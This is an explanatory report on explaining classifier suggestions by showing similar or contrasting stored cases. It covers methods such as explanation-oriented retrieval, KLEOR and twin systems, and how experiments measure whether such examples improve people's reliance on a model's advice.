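# Explaining a classifier by showing a similar case, and whether one example helps people judge its suggestions

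## What it means to explain a classification with an example

A classifier is a program that uses a description of an item to assign it to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may classify an email as spam or not spam, or a loan application as one to grant or refuse. Often the program only suggests a class, and a person accepts or rejects the suggestion. Since the person usually cannot see how the program arrived at its suggestion, designers may add an explanation. One kind of explanation shows the person another item and its class for comparison, without describing how the program works.

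*Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) describes a man at a party who wants to know whether he may drive home. His phone has DeepDrink, an imaginary app that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal alcohol limit. He weighs 80 kg, has an empty stomach, and has drunk six units of alcohol in an hour. These facts are the features, and together they form the query. The app's suggestion is "over the limit". He can accept it and leave the car, or decide that the app is wrong and drive.

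The app could support its suggestion by reporting that someone with a similar profile also tested over the limit. The man can then check how similar that person is to him. If the other drinker weighs 55 kg, the man has some reason to doubt that the comparison applies to him. He learns nothing from the example about the formula or network inside the app.

### Solving a problem with an old case

The practice of showing past items comes from case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. Later writers still cite the description of it in *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994). In one of the paper's examples, a patient reminds a physician of someone she treated two weeks ago, and she uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment to decide what to do now. The paper divides case-based reasoning into four steps.

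1. *Retrieve.* The program takes the description of the new problem and finds the most similar stored case or cases. The similarity has to lie in something that matters: the physician's reminder is useful if the two patients share important symptoms, and useless if they share a hair colour.
2. *Reuse.* The program combines the old case with the new problem to get a proposed solution. It may copy the old solution outright or adapt it to the differences between the two.
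3. *Revise.* Somebody tests the proposal, by applying it in the real world or by asking a teacher, and repairs it if it fails.
4. *Retain.* The program stores what is useful in the experience, so that the solved problem becomes a case for the next round. The reason for a failure is worth storing too.

The retaining step makes this a method of learning as well as problem solving. General knowledge of the field, such as anatomy for the physician, can support any of the steps.

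Plain classification needs much less than this, because the program can take the class of the most similar stored case without adapting anything. Aamodt and Plaza treat this as a neighbouring method, exemplar-based reasoning. They expect a typical case to have more information and more internal structure than a row of feature values with a class attached. In research on explaining classifiers, however, a case is usually just a stored item with its features and its known class or outcome.

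### Showing a case is a separate matter from reasoning with one

A classifier that works by finding the most similar case can show that case as its explanation, since the case produced the answer. A designer can also add a display of similar cases to a model that works in an entirely different way. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of such methods, use the term "case-based explanation" only for this second arrangement. Here the term means showing one or more cases to account for a classifier's output, however the classifier works, because the user sees the same thing either way.

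Poché and colleagues note that the user generally sees only the result of the retrieve step. The program finds a similar case and shows it. The user does any reusing or revising, and has to judge whether the old outcome applies to the new item.

*How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) uses house prices to show how an example can be attached to a prediction. A neural network predicts the price of a house accurately but gives no reasons. A second program searches the same records of past sales for similar houses, using information about which features the network relies on. The buyer then sees the prediction along with similar houses that sold for about that much. Keane and Kenny call the two programs together a twin system.

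Keane and Kenny adopt a distinction from earlier work between explaining how a system reached an answer and explaining why the answer is good. The neighbouring sales help with the second, because they are evidence that the price is reasonable, and would be even if the buyer had got the prediction from an estate agent. They are much weaker evidence of how the network weighed location against floor area. Poché and colleagues describe the same gap from the user's side. If the query and the example are both red and round, a person may think the model relied on colour when it relied on shape.

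Keane and Kenny also list the conditions for this arrangement to work. The network must be reasonably accurate, and the feature weights taken from it must be faithful to what it does. The retrieved houses must not be related to the query in a complicated way, and the user must know enough about houses to see the connection. Improving the software can't guarantee this last condition, because it depends on the user.

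### Three things that go by the name of "alternative example"

The word "alternative" is confusing in this literature because writers use it for items that give the user quite different information. The example of the man at the party can illustrate all of them.

A *same-class example* is another item that the model places in the class it predicted, or would rank equally with its suggestion. For the man, it is the similar drinker who was also over the limit. In *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) showed engineers "an example of an alternative design the model would have suggested". They meant a same-class example, although a reader could easily take the phrase to mean the opposite.

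A *nearest unlike neighbour* is the most similar stored case from a different class. In Keane and Smyth's data, the man has a very good one: another man of the same weight who also drank six units on an empty stomach, but took an hour and a half and was under the limit. Only the time differs, so the comparison draws his attention to it and suggests that he could wait. Keane and Smyth contrast this with a poor match, a woman of the same weight who drank 6.5 units over three hours on a full stomach. She was also under the limit, but she differs from the man in four features, so he cannot tell which of them made the difference.

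An *invented counterfactual* is an item that nobody recorded. A program alters the query's features as little as possible until the model's output changes, then shows the user the altered version. This version may be absurd. Keane and Smyth mention loan applicants who learn that they would have got the loan if they had a million-dollar salary or changed their gender.

Stored cases avoid that absurdity because they come from recorded data, but there may be no close one to show. Keane and Smyth paired cases from different classes in 20 standard datasets and counted the features that differed in each pair. They regard a difference of one or two features as good for explanation, and in nearly every dataset fewer than 1% of the pairs were that close. The highest share was 1.5%, in the blood-alcohol data. But these are shares of pairs, and a user needs only one close match. In the blood-alcohol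 data, 1.5% of 19 million pairs is about 285,000, in a collection of 9,291 cases, so many drinkers may well have a close match. In most of the other datasets the share rounds to zero, so it is more likely that a user would have no close match.

The same-class example and the nearest unlike neighbour also reveal different things about the model. The decision boundary is the line in feature space where the model's output changes from one class to another. An unlike neighbour lies on the far side of that boundary, so it gives the user some idea of where the boundary is. According to Poché and colleagues, a similar item from the same class can give confidence in a prediction or help explain a misclassification, but only close to the query. The rest of this report focuses on these two kinds of stored example and discusses invented items only for comparison.

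### What it would mean for an example to help

Experimenters measure success in several ways, and a good result on one measure can go with a bad result on another.

Two of the measures are opinions, which experimenters usually collect by questionnaire. *Convincingness* is how well the user thinks the example supports the suggestion. *Trust* is roughly the user's belief that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain. The other measures are counts of what users did. *Acceptance* is the share of suggestions that the user follows, and *accuracy* is the share of the user's final decisions that are correct. *Overreliance* is accepting suggestions that are wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting suggestions that are right.

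Users' opinions are a poor guide to how well they judge a system's suggestions, so a finding that they like examples doesn't show whether examples improve their decisions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe that a person may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, or trust it highly just because it tends to agree with them. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) cites experiments in which adding an explanation raised trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality.

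The counts can also conflict. Suppose a classifier makes 100 suggestions, 70 of them right. Each case has only two possible answers, so a user who rejects a wrong suggestion ends up with the right answer. The table compares this user's decisions with and without an explanation.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 60 | 67 |
| Right suggestions rejected (underreliance) | 10 | 3 |
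| Wrong suggestions accepted (overreliance) | 20 | 27 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 10 | 3 |
| All suggestions accepted | 80 | 94 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 70 |

Acceptance has risen from 80 to 94, but the user is correct exactly as often as before, because underreliance has fallen by seven and overreliance has risen by seven. A designer might still report the higher acceptance as a success. The user has also become worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Without the explanation, they accepted 86% of the right suggestions and 67% of the wrong ones, a gap of 19 percentage points. With it, they accepted 96% and 90%, a gap of about 6 points. The explanation did no better than chance. The user had originally rejected ten right and ten wrong suggestions, and accepting 14 of those 20 at random would, on average, also have added seven of each.

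The acceptance rate alone is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. A user who accepts 80 of these 100 suggestions could be correct anywhere from 50 to 90 times, depending on which 20 they reject. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same calculation for a model that is right two thirds of the time, where a user who follows two thirds of its recommendations may be correct in every decision or in only a third of them. The range is narrower when acceptance is very high. With 94 acceptances, it is 64 to 76, because a user who rejects only six suggestions has few chances to correct the model's mistakes or to reject its correct suggestions.

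A rise in accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because people can become more accurate by blindly accepting more suggestions, as Schoeffer et al. point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*. Suppose 70 of 100 suggestions are right, and a user accepts 80 of the 100 with no idea which are right. On average they accept 56 right ones and 24 wrong ones, reject six wrong ones, and are correct 62 times. An explanation that persuaded them to accept everything would raise that to 70. This is a real gain, but the user would have no way to catch the errors if the model started doing badly.

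Something like this may have happened in a recent experiment with explanations in words, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). The explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice, improved by 2.1 percentage points with one format of advice and 3.8 with another. But the explanations' effects on acceptance of correct and incorrect advice did not differ significantly, and the paper cautions against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell the two apart.

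The choice of baseline also matters. If the user in the table would have been correct 60 times working alone, then 70 is better than working alone but no better than accepting every suggestion. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the person or the model as the baseline, whichever does better alone. By that standard, the user in the table does no better than the baseline, with or without the explanation.

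Acceptance is also hard to interpret because people often accept a suggestion when they had already reached the same answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that a plain record of what people accepted and rejected cannot separate this from actual reliance. Researchers usually address the problem by asking for the person's own answer before showing the suggestion, as in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. They can then use the two-part measure that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues describe in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), which records how often people who started out wrong switch to a right suggestion and how often people who started out right keep their answer when the suggestion is wrong. The measure excludes cases in which the person and the model agreed from the start.

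Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition of overreliance. The user who accepted 80 suggestions at random made 24 errors by accepting wrong suggestions and 14 by rejecting right ones, which is usually counted as mainly overreliance. Yet this user would do better by accepting more. Guo and colleagues say that people overrely only if, when they disagree with the model, they side with it more often than an ideally rational person with the same information would. They count the failure to tell good suggestions from bad as a separate loss. This seems the better account of what went wrong, but it requires knowing the person's own answers and working out what the ideally rational person would have done. The simple count is far more common. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 report overreliance as a separate measure and eight report underreliance.

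## How a case-based classifier chooses the case to show

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new item the class of the most similar stored cases, so it always has an example to show, though often not a good one. Much of the research on choosing a better example has used the problem of predicting whether someone leaving a pub is over the alcohol limit for driving. *KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006) used records of 127 drinkers from Dublin pubs on one evening in February 2005. Each record gives the drinker's sex, weight, last meal, units of alcohol, hours of drinking and breathalyser result.

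### Similarity and voting

The classifier compares the query with each stored case, one feature at a time. For a category, such as sex, the similarity is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. For a number, such as weight, the classifier scales the difference by the range of values the feature can take and subtracts the result from 1:

$$\text{sim}_a(X,Q)=1-\frac{|X_a-Q_a|}{\text{range}_a}$$

Here *X* is the stored case, *Q* is the query and *a* is the feature. The overall similarity is a weighted average over the features:

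$$\text{Sim}(X,Q)=\frac{\sum_a w_a\,\text{sim}_a(X,Q)}{\sum_a w_a}$$

The weight *w* is the importance that the designer gives a feature. Cummins and Bridge set every weight to 1.

Suppose the query is a man of 80 kg who has eaten nothing and drunk 8 units in an hour and a half. The table compares him with five stored cases, using ranges of 60 kg, 20 units and 6 hours. The man who drank 6 units comes from Keane and Smyth's data, and the others are fictional.

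| Stored case | Weight | Meal | Units | Hours | Outcome | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 80 kg | None | 9 | 1.5 | Over | 0.990 |
| Man | 80 kg | None | 6.5 | 1.5 | Over | 0.985 |
| Man | 80 kg | None | 6 | 1.5 | Under | 0.980 |
| Woman | 62 kg | None | 5 | 1.5 | Over | 0.710 |
| Man | 92 kg | Full | 7 | 4.5 | Under | 0.650 |

The woman, for example, scores 0 for sex, 0.7 for weight (18 kg out of 60), 1 for the meal, 0.85 for units (3 out of 20) and 1 for time. These add up to 3.55, and dividing by the five features gives 0.71.

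The classifier then takes the *k* most similar cases and weights each one's vote by its similarity. With *k* = 3, the two men who were over the limit contribute 0.990 + 0.985 = 1.975 and the man who was under contributes 0.980, so the classifier suggests "over the limit".

A vote can be much closer than this. Cummins and Bridge give an example in which two neighbours were over the limit, each with a similarity of 0.4, and one was under, with a similarity of 0.75. "Over" wins by 0.8 to 0.75, even though the most similar case by far was under. (The paper mistakenly prints the opposite result.) They point out that an explanation that leaves out such a narrow margin is arguably misleading, and suggest showing a case for each competing outcome.

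The similarity measure is also crude. With equal weights, a mismatch in sex counts as much as a difference of 20 units of alcohol, and a snack is no closer to an empty stomach than a full meal is. Cummins and Bridge suggest measuring the distance between meals along an order (none, snack, lunch, full), which someone has to know. "None" and "snack" are then similar to degree 2/3, and "none" and "lunch" to degree 1/3.

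### Why the most similar case may explain badly

The case most similar to the query is the man who drank 9 units. If the app shows him, the user can reply that this man was over the limit because he drank more. The man who drank 6.5 units is slightly less similar but supports the suggestion far better. He drank less than the user, matches the user in everything else, and was still over the limit, so the user is even more likely to be over.

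This is an *a fortiori* argument, one whose conclusion holds all the more strongly for the new case. Lawyers argue from precedent in the same way. According to *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), the argument holds exactly when every difference between the two cases makes the new one at least as strong as the precedent. The man who drank 6.5 units meets this condition, but the man who drank 9 and the woman who drank 5 do not. The woman drank less than the query, which helps the argument, but she is also lighter, and the same amount of alcohol affects a lighter person more.

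When the classifier suggests "under the limit", a convincing example would instead be someone who was lighter, or who had drunk more, and was still under the limit.

Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004), in *Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, built a retrieval method on this idea. It looks for a case of the predicted class that lies between the query and the decision boundary. The classifier votes in the ordinary way, and then a second measure ranks cases by how well they would explain the result:

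$$\text{Exp}(X,Q,c)=\frac{\sum_a w_a\,\text{exp}_a(X,Q,c)}{\sum_a w_a}$$

Here *c* is the predicted class, and any case from a different class scores zero. The formula has the same form as the one for similarity, but each feature now has a curve that depends on the direction of the difference. When the suggestion is "over", cases with fewer units than the query score high on the units curve, and the score falls as the number of units rises above the query's. The curve is reversed when the suggestion is "under".

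Suppose the "over" curve gives 0.9 to a man who drank 1.5 units less than the query and 0.4 to a man who drank one unit more. Both match the query on the other four features, so the man who drank 6.5 units now scores 0.5/5 = 0.1 higher than the other. On plain similarity, he scored 0.005 lower. An expert preferred the case this method chose to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the exception, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query.

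Someone has to draw a curve for each feature in each class, so the pub problem needs ten. For bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children, doctors wanted the curve for a child's age to fall off much more sharply than the one for units of alcohol in the pub problem. *“Even if” Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023) reports that the designers had to redefine the curves halfway through one of the group's user tests to fit the users' judgements. This is a serious weakness, because the curves are supposed to capture what makes an example convincing.

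### Features that count against the conclusion

Because the explanation score is an average, a case can score well even if one of its features weakens the argument for the suggestion. Plain similarity can also mislead when the query and the example share a feature. Suppose that 20% of drinkers over the limit had eaten a full meal, compared with 40% of those under it. A full meal is then evidence against being over the limit. But if the drinkers in the query and the example had both eaten one, the match raises their similarity, and the user may take the shared meal as a reason for suggesting "over the limit".

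*Explaining the Pros and Cons of Conclusions in CBR* (McSherry, 2004) argues that explanations by precedent can mislead for this reason, and proposes telling the user which features support the predicted outcome and which oppose it. A numeric feature needs a threshold before it can be classed as supporting or opposing. If 80% of the drinkers over the limit had more than 5 units, compared with 30% of those under it, then having more than 5 units supports a prediction of "over" and having 5 or fewer opposes it. McSherry chooses the threshold based on the weight of evidence that the values on each side provide.

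McSherry's system, ProCon, uses a naive Bayes model to decide whether each feature supports or opposes a classification. The model treats features as independent of one another within each class. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, doubt that one model of the whole collection is enough. Blood alcohol first rises and then falls, so an extra hour can bring a person closer to the limit or further from it, depending on when it comes. A single label for a long evening would therefore be wrong for some drinkers. This objection doesn't undermine McSherry's point about shared features, but it means a "supports" or "opposes" label may be wrong for a particular query.

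Doyle's doctoral thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, combines a case near the boundary with a short text explaining to the user why the case is suitable and, in some situations, which aspects of it are not. For the woman who drank 5 units, the text could point out that she drank less than the user but is also lighter.

A more recent proposal also explains why the example stayed in its class. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) describe a bank customer with a credit score of 550 who is approved for a loan of 20,000 dollars. The app could tell him that he would also have been approved for 65,000, and that his credit score makes this possible. To find the added feature, their method moves in small steps from the query to the example and tracks how much each feature contributes to the outcome. As the loan grows, its contribution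 to acceptance shrinks, and the program names the feature whose contribution grows most. When they examined about 10,000 of the best examples from earlier methods, 89% already showed this pattern. For the man who drank 6.5 units, the added reason might be his empty stomach.

### Retrieving the nearest unlike neighbour

To find an example from the other class, the program uses the same similarity measure and picks the most similar case outside the predicted class. For the query in the table, this is the man who drank 6 units and was under the limit, with a similarity of 0.98.

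According to Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham's *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation* (2004), such a case has a different outcome because of the features that don't match, unless the data are noisy. Here only the units differ, so for men like the user the boundary falls between 6 and 8 units. If the app also shows the man who drank 6.5 units and was over, the user can narrow this to between 6 and 6.5. Showing both a same-class example and an unlike neighbour can therefore locate the boundary much more precisely than showing either alone.

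However, the most similar unlike case is not always the easiest to learn from. If the collection also held a man of 81 kg who had drunk 7.6 units in 1.7 hours on an empty stomach and was under the limit, his similarity would be 0.986, so the program would show him instead of the man who drank 6 units. But he differs from the query in three features, so it would again be hard to tell which one mattered. The average can stay high despite many differences if each is small, whereas a clear comparison needs few differences, even if they are larger. Treating values within 1% of each other as equal helps a little, but Keane and Smyth found that close unlike cases were typically still rare.

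A case's recorded outcome can also differ from what the classifier would predict for it. Suppose the collection held another man like the query who had drunk 8.5 units and was under the limit, perhaps because he miscounted his drinks or his body breaks down alcohol unusually fast. He would become the nearest unlike neighbour, with a similarity of 0.995. But if someone entered his details as a query, the men who drank 9 and 6.5 units would outvote his own record, and the classifier would predict that he was over the limit. He is on the same side of the model's boundary as the query, so his case doesn't show the user where that boundary is.

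### Finding a same-class example without hand-drawn curves

Cummins and Bridge wanted to find the same kind of example as explanation-oriented retrieval, but without using its curves. The decision boundary should lie between the query and its nearest unlike neighbour, so their method, KLEOR, uses that neighbour to find the direction of the boundary. All three versions of KLEOR reuse the classifier's existing similarity measure.

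- *Sim-Miss* picks the case of the predicted class that is most similar to the unlike neighbour.
- *Global-Sim* does the same, but considers only cases that are closer to the query than the unlike neighbour is.
- *Attr-Sim* looks at the features one by one. It prefers cases with the most features that are closer to the query's values than the unlike neighbour's are, and breaks ties by similarity to the unlike neighbour.

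For the cases in the table, all three versions pick the man who drank 6.5 units. The stricter versions matter when the cases in a class fall into separate groups. Suppose a blood-sugar level calls for treatment if it is too high or too low. The query is 14, which is too high, the nearest normal case is 5, and the treated cases are 11 and 3.5. Sim-Miss picks 3.5 because it is closest to 5, and so explains a high level with a low one. Global-Sim picks 11, because it rules out 3.5 for being further from 14 than 5 is.

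The man who was under the limit after 8.5 units misleads every version of the method. If he is the unlike neighbour, Sim-Miss looks for the over-the-limit case most like him and finds the man who drank 9 units, the weak example the method was meant to avoid. Cummins and Bridge therefore reject an unlike case if it is at least as similar to the nearest same-class case as the query is. Here, the nearest same-class case is the man who drank 9 units. His similarity is 0.99 to the query and 0.995 to the man who drank 8.5, so the program rejects the man who drank 8.5 and returns to the man who drank 6 as the unlike neighbour.

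They describe this check as a general solution, but it depends on which side of the query the nearest same-class case falls. If we add a man who drank 7.5 units and was over the limit, he becomes the nearest same-class case. The man who drank 8.5 units is less similar to this added man than the query is, so he passes the check, and Sim-Miss again shows the man who drank 9 units.

None of the versions strictly requires the example to be on the same side of the query as the boundary. For a number, the Attr-Sim condition only requires the example's value to be closer to the query's than the unlike neighbour's value is. Cummins and Bridge write that this is equivalent to having a value between the two, but the man who drank 9 units also meets the condition, because 9 is closer to the query's 8 than the neighbour's 6 is. If the collection didn't include the man who drank 6.5 units, all three versions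 would show the man who drank 9.

Cummins and Bridge split the pub data at random 100 times into 85 stored cases and 42 queries. When a method found no case that met its definition, it fell back on the nearest same-class case. This happened for 20% of queries with Sim-Miss, 24% with Attr-Sim and 41% with Global-Sim, compared with 5% for explanation-oriented retrieval, which only requires a case of the same class. The three versions of KLEOR all chose the same case 43% of the time, but each agreed with explanation-oriented retrieval on only 4% to 6% of queries. So methods that look for a case between the query and the boundary often choose different ones, although people who compared the examples usually preferred KLEOR's.

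Cases near the boundary are also the most likely to contain errors, because a wrong entry tends to put a drinker at the edge of a class. KLEOR is especially likely to show such a case, since it picks the eligible case closest to the other class. Explanation-oriented retrieval reduces this risk because its curves give lower scores to the most extreme cases. Cummins and Bridge suggest that KLEOR could also reduce it by choosing an eligible case that is only moderately similar to the unlike neighbour, which would make the example more reliable but the argument somewhat weaker.

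Later researchers call these same-class examples *semi-factuals*, because they fit an "even if" sentence, such as "Even if you had drunk only 6.5 units, you would still have been over the limit." Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, compared eight ways of finding them on seven datasets. Four of the methods used an unlike case as a guide, but the results suggested that the guide is unnecessary for finding the best examples. One method without a guide fits a simple statistical model to the cases around the query and picks the same-class neighbour to which that model gives the most marginal probability.

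Another method, which Aryal and Keane proposed themselves in their 2023 survey, looks for the same-class case that is furthest from the query on one feature while matching it on the others. Its score is the share of features that match plus the size of the difference, as a fraction of the largest such difference in the same direction. This finds distant cases well, but the score doesn't depend on which direction helps the argument. In the table, the man who drank 9 units scores 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, because nobody else over the limit drank more. The man who drank 6.5 scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, because the woman who drank 5 is twice as far from the query. The method would therefore show the man who drank 9. "Even if you had drunk 9 units, you would still have been over" is true, but it gives no reason to believe that 8 is too many. The program still needs the information that more alcohol makes "over"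 more likely, which can come from an expert's curve or from a reliable unlike neighbour.

Even a well-chosen example can support a wrong suggestion. Suppose the man who was actually under the limit after 8.5 units had been the query instead of a stored case. The classifier would have classified him as over the limit, and KLEOR would have shown him the case of the man who drank 6.5 units. This example meets the *a fortiori* condition because the two men match in every recorded feature except that the man in the query drank two units more. He could not tell from the example that the suggestion was wrong.

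## Finding examples for a model that does not reason by cases

A nearest-neighbour classifier needs its stored cases to produce an answer, whereas a neural network needs them only during training. In training, a program adjusts the numerical weights on the network's connections until the outputs fit the recorded outcomes. The designer could then delete the training data without changing the network's predictions. So if an app built on a network shows a similar drinker, the designer has had to decide what counts as similar.

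The simplest way to find a similar case is to compare feature values, as in the pub data, but this ignores the model. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts et al., 2019) gives the example of a decision tree, a classifier that works through a series of questions about an item. The first question is whether a transaction is above or below 10,000 dollars. Payments of 9,990 and 10,010 dollars may match in every other respect, yet they go down different branches, where the model may apply quite different rules. An analyst who was shown one payment to explain the other would wrongly assume that the model had treated them alike.

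### Distance between internal activations

Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed using the trained model itself to measure distance. Their network predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. Between its inputs and its output is a layer of hidden nodes, and each node computes a number, its activation, from the patient's features. To explain a prediction, the program records the activations for the query, does the same for every patient in the training data, and picks the patient with the smallest distance:

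$$d(X,Q)=\sqrt{\sum_j\big(h_j(X)-h_j(Q)\big)^2}$$

Here *h* is the activation of hidden node *j*. Two patients with different symptoms can be close by this measure if the network turns their symptoms into similar activations. According to Keane and Kenny, the paper reports no detailed results and no user trial, although later reviews regularly cite it as the main work on case-based explanation.

One weakness of the method is that it counts every hidden node equally, even one that barely affects the output. Suppose a network for the pub problem has two hidden nodes. It multiplies the first activation by 2 and the second by 0.1, adds the results, and predicts "over the limit" if the total is above 1.5. The table compares a query with two stored drinkers.

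| | Activations | Distance by activations | Activations × weights | Distance by contributions | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.9, 0.2 | – | 1.80, 0.02 | – | 1.82 | Over |
| Drinker A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.80, 0.08 | 0.06 | 1.88 | Over |
| Drinker B | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.30 | 1.20, 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.22 | Under |

Drinker B is the nearest neighbour if the program compares only activations, even though the network puts him in the other class. Drinker A differs from the query only on a node that hardly affects the network's output. If the program first multiplies each activation by its weight, A becomes the nearest by a wide margin. These products are called contributions, and the most developed twin systems rely on them.

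### Twin systems

In a twin system, such as the one for house prices, a nearest-neighbour program needs information about which features the network relies on. Researchers have tried many ways of extracting this from the network.

An early method, from a Korean group around 1999, sets one feature to zero and measures how much the network's prediction changes. Averaging this change over the training data gives the feature's weight. Every query uses the same set of weights, which is a problem when a feature matters in some situations but not in others.

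Nugent and Cunningham therefore computed new weights for each query. Their program makes many altered copies of the query, changing one feature at a time, and runs the network on each copy. It fits a linear model to the predictions, giving more influence to the copies closest to the query. The size of each coefficient shows how sensitive the prediction is to that feature, and the program uses it as the feature's weight when searching the real training cases. If the network is much more sensitive to units of alcohol than to hours, the search can return a drinker who matches the query on units instead of one who matches it on hours.

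These weights describe the network only near the query, but the retrieved case may not be near it. When blood alcohol is at its peak, a few minutes barely change it, so the linear model would give time almost no weight. The search could then return someone who stopped drinking hours earlier, even though those hours had changed their blood alcohol a great deal.

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, proposed searching by contributions instead. In a linear model, the contribution of feature *i* is its value times its weight:

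$$c_i=x_i\,w_i$$

Their method, COLE, computes the contributions for the query and for every training case, then finds the training case whose contributions are closest to the query's. In larger networks, no single weight connects an input to the output, so COLE first uses an attribution method, which divides the network's output among the inputs or hidden nodes that produced it. For images, it uses hidden nodes near the end of the network, because a single pixel means little by itself. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) explains that matching on contributions tends to find neighbours that the network puts in the same class as the query, and for similar reasons.

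Kenny and Keane tested the weighting methods by how often the nearest-neighbour program's predictions matched the network's. COLE did best, but it has several versions, and sources differ on which one performed best. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) names a version that uses an attribution method called DeepLIFT. The software documentation for DEEL-AI's *COLE* names a simpler one that multiplies activations by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each activation. A different version may show users a different example.

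Agreement is also a limited test. Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, so a high score shows that the twin imitates the network's outputs well, but not that it follows the same steps. The tests don't measure the effect on users either. Keane and Kenny searched 1,102 papers and found 21 distinct twin systems, but fewer than five papers that adequately tested with users whether cases made models easier to interpret.

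A twin can still help explain an error. In one of Keane and Kenny's examples, a network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training cases are images labelled "0" that look very much like a 6 in joined-up handwriting. The user learns that the error probably comes from the training data, and that the network may repeat it on similar images. A list of feature weights would be unlikely to reveal this.

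Even then, the user has to guess which part of the image made the cases similar. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) deals with this by marking the relevant parts, and reports that users judged ambiguous classifications more appropriately with the marks than with cases alone.

A designer can avoid the problem of imitation by building the comparison into the network. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that classifies a handwritten digit by its distance from typical examples the network has learned, so those examples take part in the decision. In 2019, Kenny and Keane considered such networks promising but hard to train and less accurate than standard ones.

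### Checking what happened to the neighbours

Twin systems look for cases that the model treats like the query. Weerts and colleagues added a check on whether the model was right about such cases. They worked on fraud detection at a Dutch bank, where a model raises an alert and an analyst decides whether the transaction is fraudulent. Their program plots similar past transactions as dots around the alert. More similar transactions are closer together, and each dot's colour shows the transaction's true class. If most of the nearby dots are false alarms, the analyst has a reason to doubt the new alert.

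The researchers compared several measures of similarity. One used plain feature values, and another used SHAP values, which show how much each feature raised or lowered the model's confidence in its prediction. Others weighted the feature values by each feature's importance to the model, either overall or for the particular alert.

They then simulated an analyst who trusts an alert more when its neighbours were real fraud, and who gives closer neighbours more influence:

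$$\text{confidence}(Q)=\frac{\sum_i y_i/d(X_i,Q)}{\sum_i 1/d(X_i,Q)}$$

Here *y* is 1 if a neighbour was fraudulent and 0 if not. Suppose the nearest neighbour, at distance 1, was fraudulent, and two others, at distances 2 and 4, were not. The simulated analyst's confidence is then 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 57%. The test was whether ranking the alerts by this number put the real positives nearer the top than ranking them by the model's own confidence score.

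On three of the four datasets, including the bank's, the simulated analyst mostly did better than the model. On the fourth, Adult, the analyst did worse on average. Similarity in SHAP values generally worked better than similarity in feature values. Ignoring the distances and just counting the neighbours gave the worst results on every dataset.

The number of neighbours matters most to anyone who plans to show a single example. On the fraud data and one other dataset, the simulated analyst typically needed about 20 neighbours to outperform the model's score. This may be because a single neighbour can only give a confidence of 0% or 100%. If 70% of transactions similar to the one being judged are fraudulent, 20 neighbours of equal weight would usually give a confidence within about 10 percentage points of 70%.

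This was a simulation, and a person looking at coloured dots may not weigh them as carefully. Four fraud analysts tried the display and rated it useful and easy to use, but the study did not measure whether it improved their decisions.

### Tracing the change from the example to the query

Even the best available example may differ from the query in several features, and the user has to guess how much each difference matters. Estate agents face the same problem when they value a house by comparing it with recent sales, so they adjust the sale prices to account for the differences. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to make these adjustments one step at a time.

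In their illustration, a similar house sold for 600,000 dollars. The program changes its features to match those of the house in question, and each change moves the price:

| Change to the similar house | Effect on price | Price after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

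(The small discrepancies come from rounding.) A second house, which sold for 710,000 dollars, comes to 662,300 after adjustments. The program averages the two results, with slightly more weight on the more similar house, and gets 620,200.

The steps show the user where the estimate comes from, and so where to question it. In this example, moving a house about 80 metres closer to downtown adds almost 45,000 dollars to the estimate. A buyer might find that hard to believe, and would not have seen it if the program had shown only the two sales.

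The trace is an approximation. The program fits a chain of straight segments to the model's output, balancing accuracy against simplicity, for instance by preferring to change each feature only once. In the illustration, the model predicts 554,400 dollars for the similar house and 504,600 dollars for the house in question, a fall of 49,800, but the trace's adjustments add up to a fall of only 29,300. Even so, in the researchers' computer tests, the traces were closer to the model's predictions than simpler adjustments were.

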